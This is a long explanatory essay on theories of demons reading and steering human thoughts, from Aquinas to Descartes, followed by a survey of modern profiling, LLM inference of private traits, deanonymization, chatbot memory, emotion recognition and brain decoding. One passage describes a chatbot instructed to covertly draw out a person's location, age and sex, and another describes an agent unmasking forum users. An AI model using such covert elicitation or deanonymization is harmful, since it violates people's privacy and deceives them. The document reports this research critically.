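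Aquinas argues at length that nothing about a tempting object, or about the will, settles in advance that a person will choose it. Blame seems to need a further claim, that this particular person, as angry as she was, could really have done otherwise. Aquinas gets from the first claim to the second by assuming that anyone who can still reason at all can resist. He doesn't prove this assumption, and perhaps no one could.

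His theory also sets no upper limit on how often temptation succeeds. In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 insulted people would retaliate if left alone. Suppose 98 retaliate when demons tempt them all. Aquinas would say that all 98 acted freely, provided none of them had lost the use of reason. The demons would still be responsible for about 18 extra quarrels, though nobody could tell for certain which ones.

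Being free doesn't make the 98 equally guilty. In *Of The Cause Of Sin, On The Part Of The Sensitive Appetite*, Aquinas says that a passion that comes before the act and draws the will toward it makes the sin less serious, because the act is less fully the person's own. He quotes Augustine as saying that the greater the temptation, the smaller the sin. A passion that comes afterward doesn't make the sin less serious. If the woman coolly decides to humiliate her rival and then feels a rush of anger because of that decision, the anger is only a sign of how much she wanted to do it.

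Aquinas doesn't discuss demons in that article, but a passion a demon stirs up comes before the act, so it should reduce the guilt too. The same should apply when a person provokes her. He doesn't explain how to measure the reduction, but he is clear that some guilt remains while she can still reason. He says that many murders and adulteries come from passion and are still grave sins, because the people involved had time to think. He is more lenient when a movement is too sudden for deliberation.

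A complete loss of reason excuses a person only if she didn't bring it on herself. A man who gets drunk on purpose is responsible for what he does while drunk, and Aquinas applies the same rule to someone who goes mad with a passion he had willingly taken up. Aquinas counts a thing as indirectly voluntary if the will could have prevented it and didn't. So if the woman had spent years going over the insult and enjoying her resentment, some of her fury would be her own doing, even if a demon chose when to set it off. If illness had caused her fury, she would be fully excused.

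Aquinas also does not think that a demon prompts every sin. He says the devil is indirectly a cause of all sins, because the devil persuaded the first man to sin and so left human nature prone to it, much as someone who dries wood is indirectly a cause of its burning. But he agrees with Origen, a third-century Greek theologian, that people would still want food and sex if there were no devil, and could still want them too much. The woman's anger could have followed the same course without a demon, from the stranger's walk to the cutting remark, and she could not have known whether one was involved.

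## Dissent and practice after Aquinas (about 1300 to 1650)

If Aquinas was right, the woman's thoughts about her old rival would be hidden from demons even if God did nothing to protect her. John Duns Scotus (about 1266 to 1308), a Franciscan who taught at Oxford and Paris, disagreed. He thought that an angel can by nature know the secrets of the heart with certainty, and that demons lack this knowledge only because God withholds it.

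### Scotus on thoughts and essences

Scotus took up the question in his *Ordinatio*, the revised version of his lectures on Lombard's *Sentences*, while discussing how one angel speaks to another. Aquinas had said that an angel's thought stays private until the angel's will directs it to someone else. Rosier-Catach (2017), in *La locutio angelica dans la scolastique médiévale*, quotes Scotus's objection that he can't see why an angel's will could hide the angel's act of understanding any more than its essence.

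The objection is a strong one because Aquinas accepted that angels see one another's essences. An act of understanding is just as immaterial as the essence, it is in the same angel, and it exists now. If nothing hides the one, it is hard to say what hides the other. (Kainz's modern complaint, which Casey tried to answer, is quite similar.)

Aquinas could reply that angels know things through the species God gave them, and that these don't represent acts of will. But according to *Angelic Nature And Knowledge*, Scotus held that an angel can also receive ideas from objects themselves, even without senses.

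His account of human souls after death is similar. Salamon (2019), in *Poznanie, jakim dysponuje dusza oddzielona od ciała po śmierci*, explains that for Scotus a soul without a body can still learn about something new to it, such as a stone. It can even know the stone "intuitively", as a thing that exists here and now. This requires only an intellect and an object that is present. An image wouldn't be enough, because people can have an image of a thing whether or not it is there.

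If this also holds for the woman's anger, Aquinas's argument loses an important premise. Her thought is present and real, so an angel beside her would need no inborn likeness of it to know it. Aquinas could still be right that only God can move her will, but that would no longer explain why only God can see the movement.

### What depends on permission

In Aquinas's comparison, an official doesn't know what order the king has given directly to a citizen. In Scotus's version, the official is able to read the king's letter, but the king keeps it from him.

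A natural limit has no exceptions, but God could lift a prohibition for a particular demon, victim or time, and the victim would have no way of knowing. Such exceptions make some of the old stories easier to explain. If the diviner Albicerius really did recite the line of Virgil that a man was thinking of, Scotus could say that God had let a demon see it, while Aquinas would have to find a bodily sign that revealed the line.

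Scotus's view is harder to reconcile with Scripture. Jeremiah seems to say that searching the heart belongs to God, but for Scotus it belongs to God only because God doesn't share it. Later summaries don't make clear how widely God withholds it. *Angelic Nature And Knowledge* mentions only demons, but the Jesuit Vázquez, in his commentary on Aquinas, *Commentariorvm, Ac Dispvtationvm In Primam Partem Sancti Thomæ Tomvs* (printed in 1620), attributes to Scotus and others the view that God's will alone stops angels from knowing the secrets of the heart.

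Scholars also disagree somewhat about what Scotus was trying to achieve. Suarez-Nani, in *Lire la pensée comme dans un livre*, reads him as wanting to preserve each person's secrets and the private nature of language, which seems the opposite of putting thoughts in plain view. The two readings may be compatible. Rosier-Catach notes that, for Scotus, speaking means freely giving a thought to someone, and the speaker alone causes the hearer to understand it. An angel that merely saw another's thought would therefore not have been told anything.

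We can't tell from the behavior of demons whether Aquinas or Scotus was right. Evagrius's demons retreat and watch for a neglected virtue, and the devil tests Job, but they would do the same whether they were unable by nature to see thoughts, as Aquinas held, or God prevented them, as Scotus held. The practical advice for the person being tempted is also the same on both views.

### Other dissenters and the Thomist reply

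Vázquez names two theologians, both Dominicans like Aquinas, who held that angels know what human thoughts and acts of will are and also what they are about. Durandus of Saint-Pourçain was well known for departing from Aquinas. Hervaeus Natalis is more surprising, because he spent much of his career defending Aquinas, often against Durandus.

William of Ockham, an English Franciscan of the next generation, partly agreed with them. Rosier-Catach reports that he distinguished two meanings of speaking in the mind. If it means forming a mental word that others could perceive, neither a human nor an angel can hide it from anyone. If it means wanting one listener and not another to see the thought, an angel can speak to only one of them.

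Giles of Rome, an Augustinian friar, kept Aquinas's view that acts of will are hidden but found a real gap in his account of angelic speech. If one angel can't see another's will, it can't tell an idle thought from one the other means to share. Giles concluded that an angel has to express a thought in some further way, beyond wanting to be understood, before it counts as speech.

Giles also thought that an angel could see the general content of another's thought, but not the particular. It might see that the other was thinking of a bird, but not which bird. He said that knowing a thing this generally is almost the same as not knowing it. That may be true of birds, but a demon could learn a good deal from knowing only that a monk was thinking about food.

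Most theologians still held that angels can't naturally know the secrets of the heart, but they disagreed about why. Vázquez gave the question ten chapters. He distinguished four explanations of the majority view and described how Cajetan and Sylvester of Ferrara, the two leading commentators on Aquinas in the early sixteenth century, each replied to Durandus.

*Angelic Nature And Knowledge* presents the Thomist argument that secret thoughts have no necessary connection with the nature of the soul or with anything physical, so an angel that fully understood both could still be mistaken about those thoughts. This is a good reason to think an angel couldn't infer a thought from a person's nature. But Scotus holds that an angel sees the thought directly, and this argument doesn't show why it couldn't. The Thomists answer that Scotus has misunderstood what kinds of object different intellects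 are suited to know. The dispute about secret thoughts therefore depends on a larger one about how any mind knows anything, on which neither side was likely to give way.

### The *Malleus Maleficarum*

The inquisitor Heinrich Kramer had little interest in this debate when he wrote the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches", 1486–87), a manual on finding and prosecuting witches. The book also names his fellow Dominican Jacob Sprenger as an author, but historians doubt that Sprenger wrote much of it. In part one, question 7, Kramer asks whether devils working through witches can sway people's minds to love or hatred.

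Kramer takes most of his answer from Aquinas. He argues that devils can't force the will, but they can stir the images and humors that incline it. On secret thoughts he follows the *Summa Theologiae* almost word for word, including the example of doctors who recognize a passion from the pulse.

Kramer isn't always careful. He writes that a man runs from a wolf by instinct, which Aquinas had said only of animals. He also writes that the devil can impress a form on the intellect, which Aquinas denied, but Kramer later tells preachers that the devil reaches the mind only through phantasms. He takes Augustine's second thoughts about how demons learn what people are thinking as reluctance to admit that the devil knows inner thoughts at all. Augustine had been willing to consider that demons had a further, spiritual power.

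Kramer writes that when a thought has only a vague effect on the body, the devil can't be certain what it is, and then he troubles good people chiefly in dreams. When the effect is strong, the devil can tell whether someone's thoughts have turned to envy or lust, but Kramer leaves open whether the devil can be certain of the details. This is close to what Aquinas had said in *De veritate*, and it is probably the most cautious passage in the question.

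Kramer adds the witch to Aquinas's account of images and humors, which doesn't require one. He admits that devils can do all this without a witch's help, and says only that they sometimes act at her request because of a pact. His evidence includes a story from the monks of one monastery, who said that an old woman had bewitched and killed three abbots in succession and driven a fourth mad. She had supposedly boasted that they couldn't stop loving her because they had eaten her excrement. Kramer regrets that there was no case for bringing her to trial.

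Kramer then lists signs that a man's infatuation comes from a witch. The man has a beautiful and honest wife. Words, blows and shame do not make him stop. He travels great distances to his mistress by day and night over bad roads, and sometimes something seems to carry him off suddenly. These signs show at most that the man is badly infatuated, not that a witch caused it. Kramer quotes Origen's remark that people would lust even without a devil. He also cites Amnon, who fell sick with love for his sister Tamar, as a case of lust that came from the devil without witchcraft, yet Amnon would have shown at least the second sign.

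An inquisitor, unlike Aquinas, had to decide whether a demon was behind a particular quarrel or love affair. A person's life might depend on the answer, but the theory gave the inquisitor no way to find it. Aquinas had asked how far the tempted person was guilty, but Kramer's signs shift the blame toward the mistress. They also fit badly with Kramer's statement that nobody can force the will, because he describes men who cannot stop and quotes a comparison of such a man to a ship without a rudder.

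### Ignatius on secrecy and weak points

Ignatius of Loyola (1491 to 1556), the Basque soldier who founded the Jesuits, was more concerned with what tempted people should do. His *Spiritual Exercises*, printed in 1548, is a handbook for guiding someone through about a month of prayer. It includes rules for "discernment of spirits", or working out whether an impulse comes from God, a good angel or "the enemy".

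In one rule, the enemy behaves like a false lover trying to seduce a man's daughter or wife. The lover wants her to keep his words secret, because he knows he will fail once she tells her father or husband. The enemy likewise wants people to keep his suggestions secret, and hates it when they tell a good confessor or someone else who knows his tricks.

Ignatius explains only that the enemy then sees he can't succeed. Aquinas's psychology gives a better reason. Passion makes whatever it favors look good, and the confessor doesn't feel that passion. If the woman tells a friend about the cutting remark she has prepared, the friend may find it merely cruel.

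Evagrius had warned, though, that demons learn from a monk's words whether he has taken up a suggestion, so someone who describes a temptation aloud tells any demon in the room that it has worked. Cassian knew this danger, and he still described monks who told an elder about every troubling thought. He and Ignatius evidently believed that a second opinion was worth more than secrecy. That seems right, since the demon could probably have learned much of it from the person's face.

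Another rule compares the enemy to a commander who inspects a castle and attacks its weakest side. Aquinas had used nearly the same image, but Ignatius also gives people a way to find their own weaknesses. They choose one fault, count their lapses twice a day, mark each with a dot on a ruled line, and compare the results from day to day and week to week. After a month, they have roughly the record that Evagrius's demons were trying to compile about them.

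Ignatius also tells people in "desolation", his word for gloom, restlessness and lost confidence in God, to keep to the decisions they made before it began. The advice would work without demons too, because moods pass and decisions often can't be undone. But the earlier decision may have been a bad one. Someone who joined a monastery in a burst of enthusiasm may see the drawbacks only when the enthusiasm is gone.

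Ignatius partly deals with this in a second set of rules, for people the enemy tempts with things that seem good. The enemy may start with a devout thought that suits the person and lead gradually to something worse. Ignatius therefore tells people to examine the whole course of a thought, including where it ended, and to remember the pattern for next time.

Ignatius makes one exception. He says that only God can give joy "without preceding cause", because only the creator can enter and leave the soul as he likes. Gennadius and Aquinas had said much the same about who can enter a soul, but Ignatius uses the idea to test whether joy comes from God. The test requires people to know that nothing prompted the joy, which may be hard because, on Aquinas's account, a demon can stir the humors and images without anyone noticing. Ignatius also warns that even after such joy, people soon start making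 plans of their own, which they should examine carefully before acting on them.

### Teresa's visions

Telling a confessor helps only if the confessor gives good advice. Teresa of Ávila (1515 to 1582), a Spanish nun who reformed the Carmelite order, had visions of Christ that several of her advisers attributed to the devil. In her autobiography she writes that one of them ordered her to make an obscene gesture of contempt whenever she had a vision. She obeyed, though it distressed her greatly.

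In *The Interior Castle* (1577), Teresa reports that a learned man thought this advice was wrong. He said that the devil is a great painter, and that if the devil showed him a lifelike picture of Christ, he would use it to increase his own devotion, because a good picture is still good even if a wicked man painted it. On this view, a person can benefit from a vision without knowing where it came from, as long as it only prompts her to do what she ought to do already.

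The source of a vision or voice matters more when it tells Teresa to do something new. She thinks that inner voices may come from God, the devil or a person's own imagination, and that melancholy people are especially likely to imagine them. She judges them mainly by their effects. God's words have power, so a frightened person who hears "do not be afraid" becomes calm at once. They also leave peace behind and stay in the memory for a long time.

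Some of these signs are more reliable than others. If a demon can work on the heart and its spirits, as Aquinas thought, it could presumably produce a feeling of calm. Lasting humility or patience would be harder to fake, because these depend on what the person keeps choosing. But they take months to show, and the person may have to decide sooner whether to obey the voice. Teresa's rule is that nobody should act on such a voice in any serious matter without asking a learned and prudent confessor, however certain they are that it came from God.

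Teresa also knew the doctrine about secret thoughts. She writes that the devil can't interfere with the soul's deepest union with God or even know about it, since people say he doesn't understand our thoughts, and the union is even more secret. She was not a trained theologian, and "people say" suggests that she heard the doctrine from her confessors or in sermons.

In *demonic possession and artificial intelligence*, a philosophy teacher who doesn't share Teresa's belief in constant spiritual warfare still finds influence through the imagination more disturbing than control of the body. People who act on a false vision choose to act, so the act seems to be theirs, but someone else has supplied the beliefs behind it. Aquinas would agree that the choice was theirs, but he would probably add that they are less to blame if they had no reason to suspect the vision.

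### Descartes's deceiver

René Descartes, a Jesuit-educated French philosopher, imagines a much more powerful deceiver in his *Meditations* (1641). He wanted to find out whether he could be certain of anything. He notes that his senses sometimes mislead him and that he has often dreamed he was sitting by the fire when he was in bed. He reasons that an all-powerful God could even make him go wrong whenever he adds two and three.

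Descartes finds that his old beliefs keep coming back out of habit. To resist them, he supposes that a malicious demon "of the utmost power and cunning" is doing everything it can to deceive him. He imagines that the sky, the earth, colors and sounds are illusions, and that he has no hands, eyes, flesh or blood. He may not be able to discover any truth then, but he can refuse to agree to anything false, and the demon can't stop him.

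Descartes's deceiver could do far more than Aquinas's demon. The demon has to work with images stored in a bodily organ, while the deceiver needs neither and could deceive someone who had never had a body. The demon also acts only as far as God allows, whereas Descartes imagines his deceiver in God's place, with nobody above it.

The victims also differ in their ability to reason. Aquinas thought that dreamers and the possessed take images for real things because their reason isn't working to correct them. Descartes's meditator reasons well but still can't detect the illusion, since any observation he used to check it could be part of it. Confiding in a confessor, as Ignatius recommends, wouldn't help, because the confessor might be an illusion too.

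Neither deceiver can simply make a person agree. Aquinas held that the intellect is free to accept or reject whatever is merely probable, and Descartes relies on a similar freedom. Later in the *Meditations*, he says that people err when they judge things they don't clearly understand, and that they can avoid error by not judging. But he says that when he understands something very clearly, he can't help believing it. A deceiver that could make a falsehood seem that clear would have his agreement. Descartes rules this out only by arguing that God exists and would not allow it, so he too depends on God for protection.

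Descartes does find one belief that the deceiver can't make false, which is that he exists while he is thinking. Aquinas had also thought that people are aware of their own thinking as they think, but he used the point to explain what a person knows that a demon doesn't.

Descartes says he can safely take doubt this far because he is concerned for the moment only with knowledge, not action. The woman facing her rival can put off judging whether he meant to insult her, but she can't put off acting, because he is standing in front of her and saying nothing is also a decision. Descartes also admits that keeping up his doubts is hard work and that a kind of laziness soon draws him back to his ordinary beliefs.

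## Machines that infer traits and thoughts from data (2013 to 2026)

Software now makes guesses of the kind Aquinas attributed to demons, but it relies on records more than on bodily signs such as blushing. People leave these records whenever they "like" a page, search, buy something or type a question to a chatbot. Profiling means inferring a person's traits, views or states from such records. Researchers can check these guesses, unlike those of demons, by asking the people concerned.

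### How profiling works

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, used a method that most later work resembles. They collected the Facebook likes of 58,466 American volunteers and, for some or all of them, profile details, survey answers and psychological test results. They made a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 things a person could like, with a 1 marking each like. They then compressed the columns into 100 features, each summarizing a pattern of likes that tend to go together.

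Next the researchers fitted a model, here a formula that gives each feature a weight. A computer chose the weights that brought the formula's results as close as possible to the traits the researchers already knew. For a yes-or-no trait, the formula gave a probability. To test the model fairly, they fitted it on nine-tenths of the people, predicted the traits of the remaining tenth, and repeated this with a different tenth each time until they had a prediction for everyone.

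The model can predict a trait from a like without any explanation of why the two are correlated. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence, though the researchers could see no obvious connection. Fewer than 5 percent of the users they had labeled as gay had liked an explicitly gay group, so avoiding such groups would have done little to hide a user's sexual orientation.

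The best-known result is that the model distinguished gay from straight men "in 88% of cases". This means that if one man were picked at random from each group, the model would give the gay man the higher score 88 percent of the time. Outside a study, nobody supplies such pairs, so the base rate, or the share of people who have the trait, matters a great deal. Here it was 4.3 percent.

Suppose someone applies a model about this accurate to 10,000 men, of whom 430 are gay. If it is set to flag 80 percent of the gay men, it also flags 20 percent of the others. That makes 344 gay men and 1,914 straight ones, so only about 15 percent of the flags are correct. A stricter setting that flags only 2 percent of the straight men would flag about 35 percent of the gay men, if the scores in each group follow a bell curve. Most of the flags would still be wrong, with roughly 150 correct and 190 incorrect,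 and the model would miss 280 gay men.

An advertiser might be pleased with this, since the flagged group contains several times the usual share of likely customers. But a government that used the same model to decide whom to arrest would mostly arrest the wrong people, even by its own standards.

### Likes and personality

Psychologists usually describe personality by the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They measure how well a prediction matches questionnaire results by a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. Kosinski and colleagues got 0.43 for openness and less for the other four.

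They pointed out that 0.43 was close to 0.50, the correlation between people's openness scores when they took the same questionnaire twice. But 0.50 is low for a personality test, so coming close to it doesn't show that the model is nearly as good as a typical test. The questionnaire had only 20 questions for all five traits. Repeat attempts at Big Five questionnaires usually correlate at about 0.67 to 0.85, according to *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment* (Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev, 2021).

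Youyou and colleagues (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, studied 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-question personality test. Predictions from Facebook likes correlated with people's own answers at 0.56, while ratings by their Facebook friends correlated at 0.49. Stanford University (2015) announced that a computer could judge a person as accurately as a spouse.

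One of the paper's reviewers was less impressed, and explained why in Hogan Assessments' *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?* Hogan sells personality tests, so it has an interest in the answer. The reviewer converts the two correlations into rates of agreement. If you think you are above average on a trait, the computer's rating will match yours 78 percent of the time, and your friends' ratings will match 74.5 percent of the time. These figures are probably too high, because they come from a rule of thumb. If the scores follow bell curves, the correct figures are about 69 and 66 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

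The reviewer also notes that the computer and the friends were largely right about different things. Each still predicted people's answers fairly well after the researchers controlled for the other. Since a like is something people choose to say about themselves, the study partly shows that people describe themselves consistently.

Later work has mostly found weaker results. Novikov and colleagues reviewed 220 papers and found that only 20 percent reported using separate data for fitting, adjusting and testing their models. Among those, the highest credible correlations were between 0.42 and 0.48, depending on the trait. Two questionnaires for the same trait usually correlate at 0.6 to 0.9. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarizes an earlier meta-analysis in which the average correlation for social media data was 0.29 to 0.40.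 Predictions at this level are useful for sorting large groups but are poor evidence about any one person.

### What language models infer from text

The older method needs data from thousands of people whose traits are already known. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can often infer traits without such data, because it has learned from a vast amount of text how different kinds of people write and what they write about.

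*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. The researchers gave it comments from 520 real Reddit profiles and had it guess details such as location, age, income and relationship status. Its first guess was right 85.5 percent of the time, at about a hundredth of what human readers would cost.

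The 85.5 percent needs some qualification because the researchers inferred the answers from the Reddit users' comments instead of asking the users themselves. They tested the model only on the 1,066 answers, out of a possible 4,160, that they were at least fairly sure about, so the model was mostly inferring things that a careful human could also infer. Its performance is still striking, since the researchers could use search engines and see which forums the comments came from.

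Removing obvious clues from the text only partly prevented such inferences. When software deleted names, places, dates and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from 86 percent to about 55 percent. The deletions worked better where people had stated a fact about themselves than where a reader had to work it out from slang or context.

A chatbot can also ask questions to learn about someone, much as Cassian's demons tried suggestions on a monk. Staab and colleagues instructed one to chat pleasantly with a second chatbot, which was playing a person, while secretly finding out where that person lived and their age and sex. The first chatbot was right 59 percent of the time, although the person being played had been told not to reveal these things. The researchers used a second chatbot because they thought it would be unethical to try this on real people.

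Someone's city, job and hobbies may be enough to find their name. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web access named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of one to four dollars each. It declined to name nearly all the rest.

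Lermen and colleagues say that these people were much easier to find than most anonymous users, who don't usually start by publishing their names. The agent used clues that a skilled investigator would also have noticed, but an investigation that might have taken hours is now cheap enough to run on anyone. The base rate also matters, because if the person being sought isn't among the candidates, every name the agent gives will be wrong.

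### Profiles from chat histories

People tell chatbots more than they post on Reddit. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who had also given their age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which people described themselves and had a language model infer these three facts from the rest.

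The reported results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are lowered by both wrong labels and missed ones. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. The gender result is less impressive than it looks because two-thirds of the users were men. Guessing "man" every time would have been right for about 66 percent of people, and the model was right for roughly 76 percent.

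The model made more mistakes about some groups than others. It got the gender of half of the women wrong, usually by labeling them men, and got the age wrong for all 59 users aged 45 or over. It also placed about half of the Pakistanis in other countries, often the United States or Britain. In its written explanations, it repeatedly treated technical questions as a sign of a man, fluent English as a sign of an American, and up-to-date interests as a sign of youth. Such explanations don't always reveal how a model reached its answer, but these fit its errors. The model would therefore be fairly likely to misidentify a woman who writes software in Lahore.

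For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers could compare ChatGPT histories with Google and YouTube histories. ChatGPT histories best predicted age, education and voting preference, while searches were better for predicting gender, religion and income. The best score for voting preference was only 0.52, but the researchers used an open model much weaker than the best models available in late 2026, and those would probably do better.

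Recent studies disagree on how well language models can infer personality. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026), seven commercial language models rated people's personalities from video diaries and recordings of them saying whatever came to mind. The models' scores matched people's own ratings about as closely as ratings from friends and family usually do, or more closely. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* reports that more than 160 people took part and that the study didn't compare the models with the participants' own friends and family. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a chatbot assessed people through guided conversation, and its scores correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.38 to 0.58.

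In *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four models interviews with 555 adults about recent emotional experiences. The models' personality estimates correlated only weakly with the adults' test scores, never above 0.27. But the study used mostly small models and a ten-question test, which is a rough measure of personality. They also deleted common English words from the interviews using a standard list that includes "I" and "not", so a model would receive only "happy" where someone had said "I was not happy". Wright and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to what current models can do.

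### What assistants hold

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, distinguish what a system stores from what it can infer. If someone asks a chatbot to help write an email requesting sick leave, the system may store that she asked for leave. It could also infer her position at work, how she gets on with her manager and something about her health, although she mentioned none of these.

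The researchers showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their chat histories. The users were generally more curious than upset, but they were much less willing to let advertisers use the inferences than to let the chatbot's operator use them. People willing to share their chat histories for research may be less concerned about such inferences than most people.

ChatGPT saves notes about its users as well as their conversations. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, examined 179,057 conversations from the same four countries and found personal health information in about 21 percent. They also examined 7,051 saved notes and concluded that ChatGPT had saved more than 95 percent of them without being asked. They identified requests by searching for phrases like "remember this", so they may have missed some that were worded differently, but surely too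 few to change the overall finding.

Some notes made a passing complaint look permanent. In one disguised example, the system recorded that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". Someone reading the note a year later could not tell whether the cough had gone. These notes predate OpenAI's newer system, which builds a picture of the user in the background from many conversations. In Europe, people can use data protection law to get copies of their histories, as the participants in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) did.

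Newer assistants can see more than what people type to them. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, December 2026) reported that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026) reported that Meta's rival agent, Muse, had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada within a month and a half. An agent with access to someone's email can also read messages from friends, doctors and employers who never signed up for the agent.

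Users can't be sure who will hold their data later. Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Its users' conversations were among the things it might sell, and 42 state attorneys general objected, as TechSpot (November 2026) reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. In early December the company announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. It said that user data would go with the platform, except for the data of users under 18. Someone who confided in a companion in 2024 trusted a company that may soon have a different owner. (Whether any of this data makes persuasion more effective is a separate question, which experiments have tested directly.)

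### Faces and voices

Other software is meant to identify what a person is feeling from their face or voice. Developers usually show people photographs or recordings, ask them to name the emotion, and fit a model to their answers. The model therefore predicts which emotion observers would name, which may not be what the person felt.

Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence on faces and found them an unreliable guide to emotion. Adults scowl only about 30 percent of the time when they are angry. They also scowl when concentrating, confused or suffering from indigestion. An objector in Aquinas's *On Evil* made the same complaint about blushing.

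Suppose office workers are angry 5 percent of the time, and scowl 30 percent of the time when angry and 5 percent of the time when not. In 1,000 moments there will be 15 angry scowls and about 48 scowls without anger. Software that detected scowls perfectly and reported each one as anger would be wrong about three times out of four.

Some evidence supports the other side. Cowen and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used software to analyze 6 million videos from 144 countries, and found that particular expressions tended to go with similar occasions, such as weddings or fireworks, around the world. But the study measured what was happening around people, not what they felt, and a wedding guest may smile for a photograph without feeling happy.

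Voices present a similar problem, because it is easier to hear that someone is agitated than whether they are pleased. Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Dawn of the transformer era in speech emotion recognition*, found that recent models had become much better at telling whether someone is pleased, largely because they had learned to pick up the speaker's words.

Emotions are much easier to infer when the situation is known. A scowl on camera is weak evidence of what a person feels, but an AI assistant with access to the email the person just opened could make a much better guess. Since February 2025, European Union law has banned the use of AI to infer emotions from faces, voices and other bodily data at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

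### Brain decoding

All the methods described above use something a person does or shows. Brain decoding uses brain activity itself, so it comes closest to reading a thought the person has kept private.

*Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang et al., 2023) describes a system that decodes stories from functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow in the brain. Three people each spent 16 hours in a scanner listening to stories. The researchers used each person's recordings to fit a separate model that predicted how that person's brain would respond to a given passage. To decode a new story, the system used a language model to propose many possible continuations and kept those whose predicted responses best matched the scan.

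Blood flow changes slowly, so a single scan can reflect more than 20 words, and the system seldom recovered the exact words. Its word error rate was 92 to 94 percent, compared with about 96 percent without the brain recordings. It did much better on meaning. For 72 to 82 percent of the time points, the decoded text was closer in meaning to the story than chance would explain. When a speaker said that she didn't have her driver's license yet, the system produced a sentence about a woman who hadn't started learning to drive. It also worked on stories that people silently told themselves, though less well.

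The subjects could defeat the decoder. While a story played, they tried counting by sevens, naming animals and silently telling themselves a different story. The last two made the decoding of the story they were hearing much worse. A decoder trained on one person also worked poorly on another, so at that time decoding anyone required many hours of that person's cooperation.

That second protection has since weakened. Tang and Huth (2025), in *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, adapted a decoder from people who had done the long training to new people, who needed only about an hour in the scanner and could spend it watching silent films. The new people still had to stay motionless and pay attention. Horikawa (2025), in *Mind captioning*, produced written descriptions of short videos from the brain activity of six people watching them. The descriptions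 could be used to pick the right video out of 100 about half the time, and the method also worked to some extent when people were only remembering a video.

Electrodes inside the brain give much more accurate results. Card and colleagues (2024), in *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, implanted them in a man who could no longer speak clearly because of ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. On his second day using the system, after less than two hours of further training, it recognized about 90 percent of the words he was trying to say, from a vocabulary of 125,000. It later reached 97.5 percent. But he was trying to speak aloud and wanted the computer to understand him.

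In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz and colleagues (2025) decoded words that people only imagined saying. The four participants had severe paralysis and already had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls speech. When they imagined saying sentences the researchers had given them, the word error rate was 14 to 33 percent with a vocabulary of 50 words, and 26 to 54 percent with a vocabulary of 125,000.

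The researchers also tested whether the system might pick up words that people didn't mean to send. They asked people to count colored shapes on a screen, without telling them to count in words, and could detect the numbers going up. When they asked more open questions, such as one about a favorite movie quotation, the output was mostly nonsense. So the system can detect some private speech, at least when the researchers have a good idea of what to look for.

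The researchers tried two safeguards. In the first, they trained the system to treat inner speech as silence and respond only when someone was trying to speak. In the second, the system decoded nothing until the user thought of an unusual phrase, "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognized more than 98 percent of the time. Both should work well for a patient whose doctors want to protect her privacy, but they wouldn't protect anyone from the people who run the system, who could leave them out.

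### Words and intentions

Even a perfect record of someone's inner speech wouldn't establish what that person intends, because people can rehearse words without meaning them. The woman who met her old rival might silently say "get out" and never say it aloud.

So far, decoders can recover only some simple intentions. The first safeguard works because trying to speak and imagining speech produce different brain activity, so the system could detect that she had begun to say the words, but not much earlier whether she was going to. In *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, Haynes and colleagues (2007) asked eight people to decide privately whether to add or subtract two numbers they hadn't seen yet. From scans taken while the participants waited, the researchers could identify their choices up to 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

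This shows that an intention can be detected before the person acts on it. But the researchers offered only two choices and recorded many examples of each from the same person. Nobody has scans of the woman deciding whether to humiliate her rival, and she may not have settled on a plan that a decoder could find.

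## Experiments on persuasion by AI (2023 to 2026)

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on social media that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. He added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes", so Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, reported the post as a warning. The Decoder, in *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025), concluded that he had been right.

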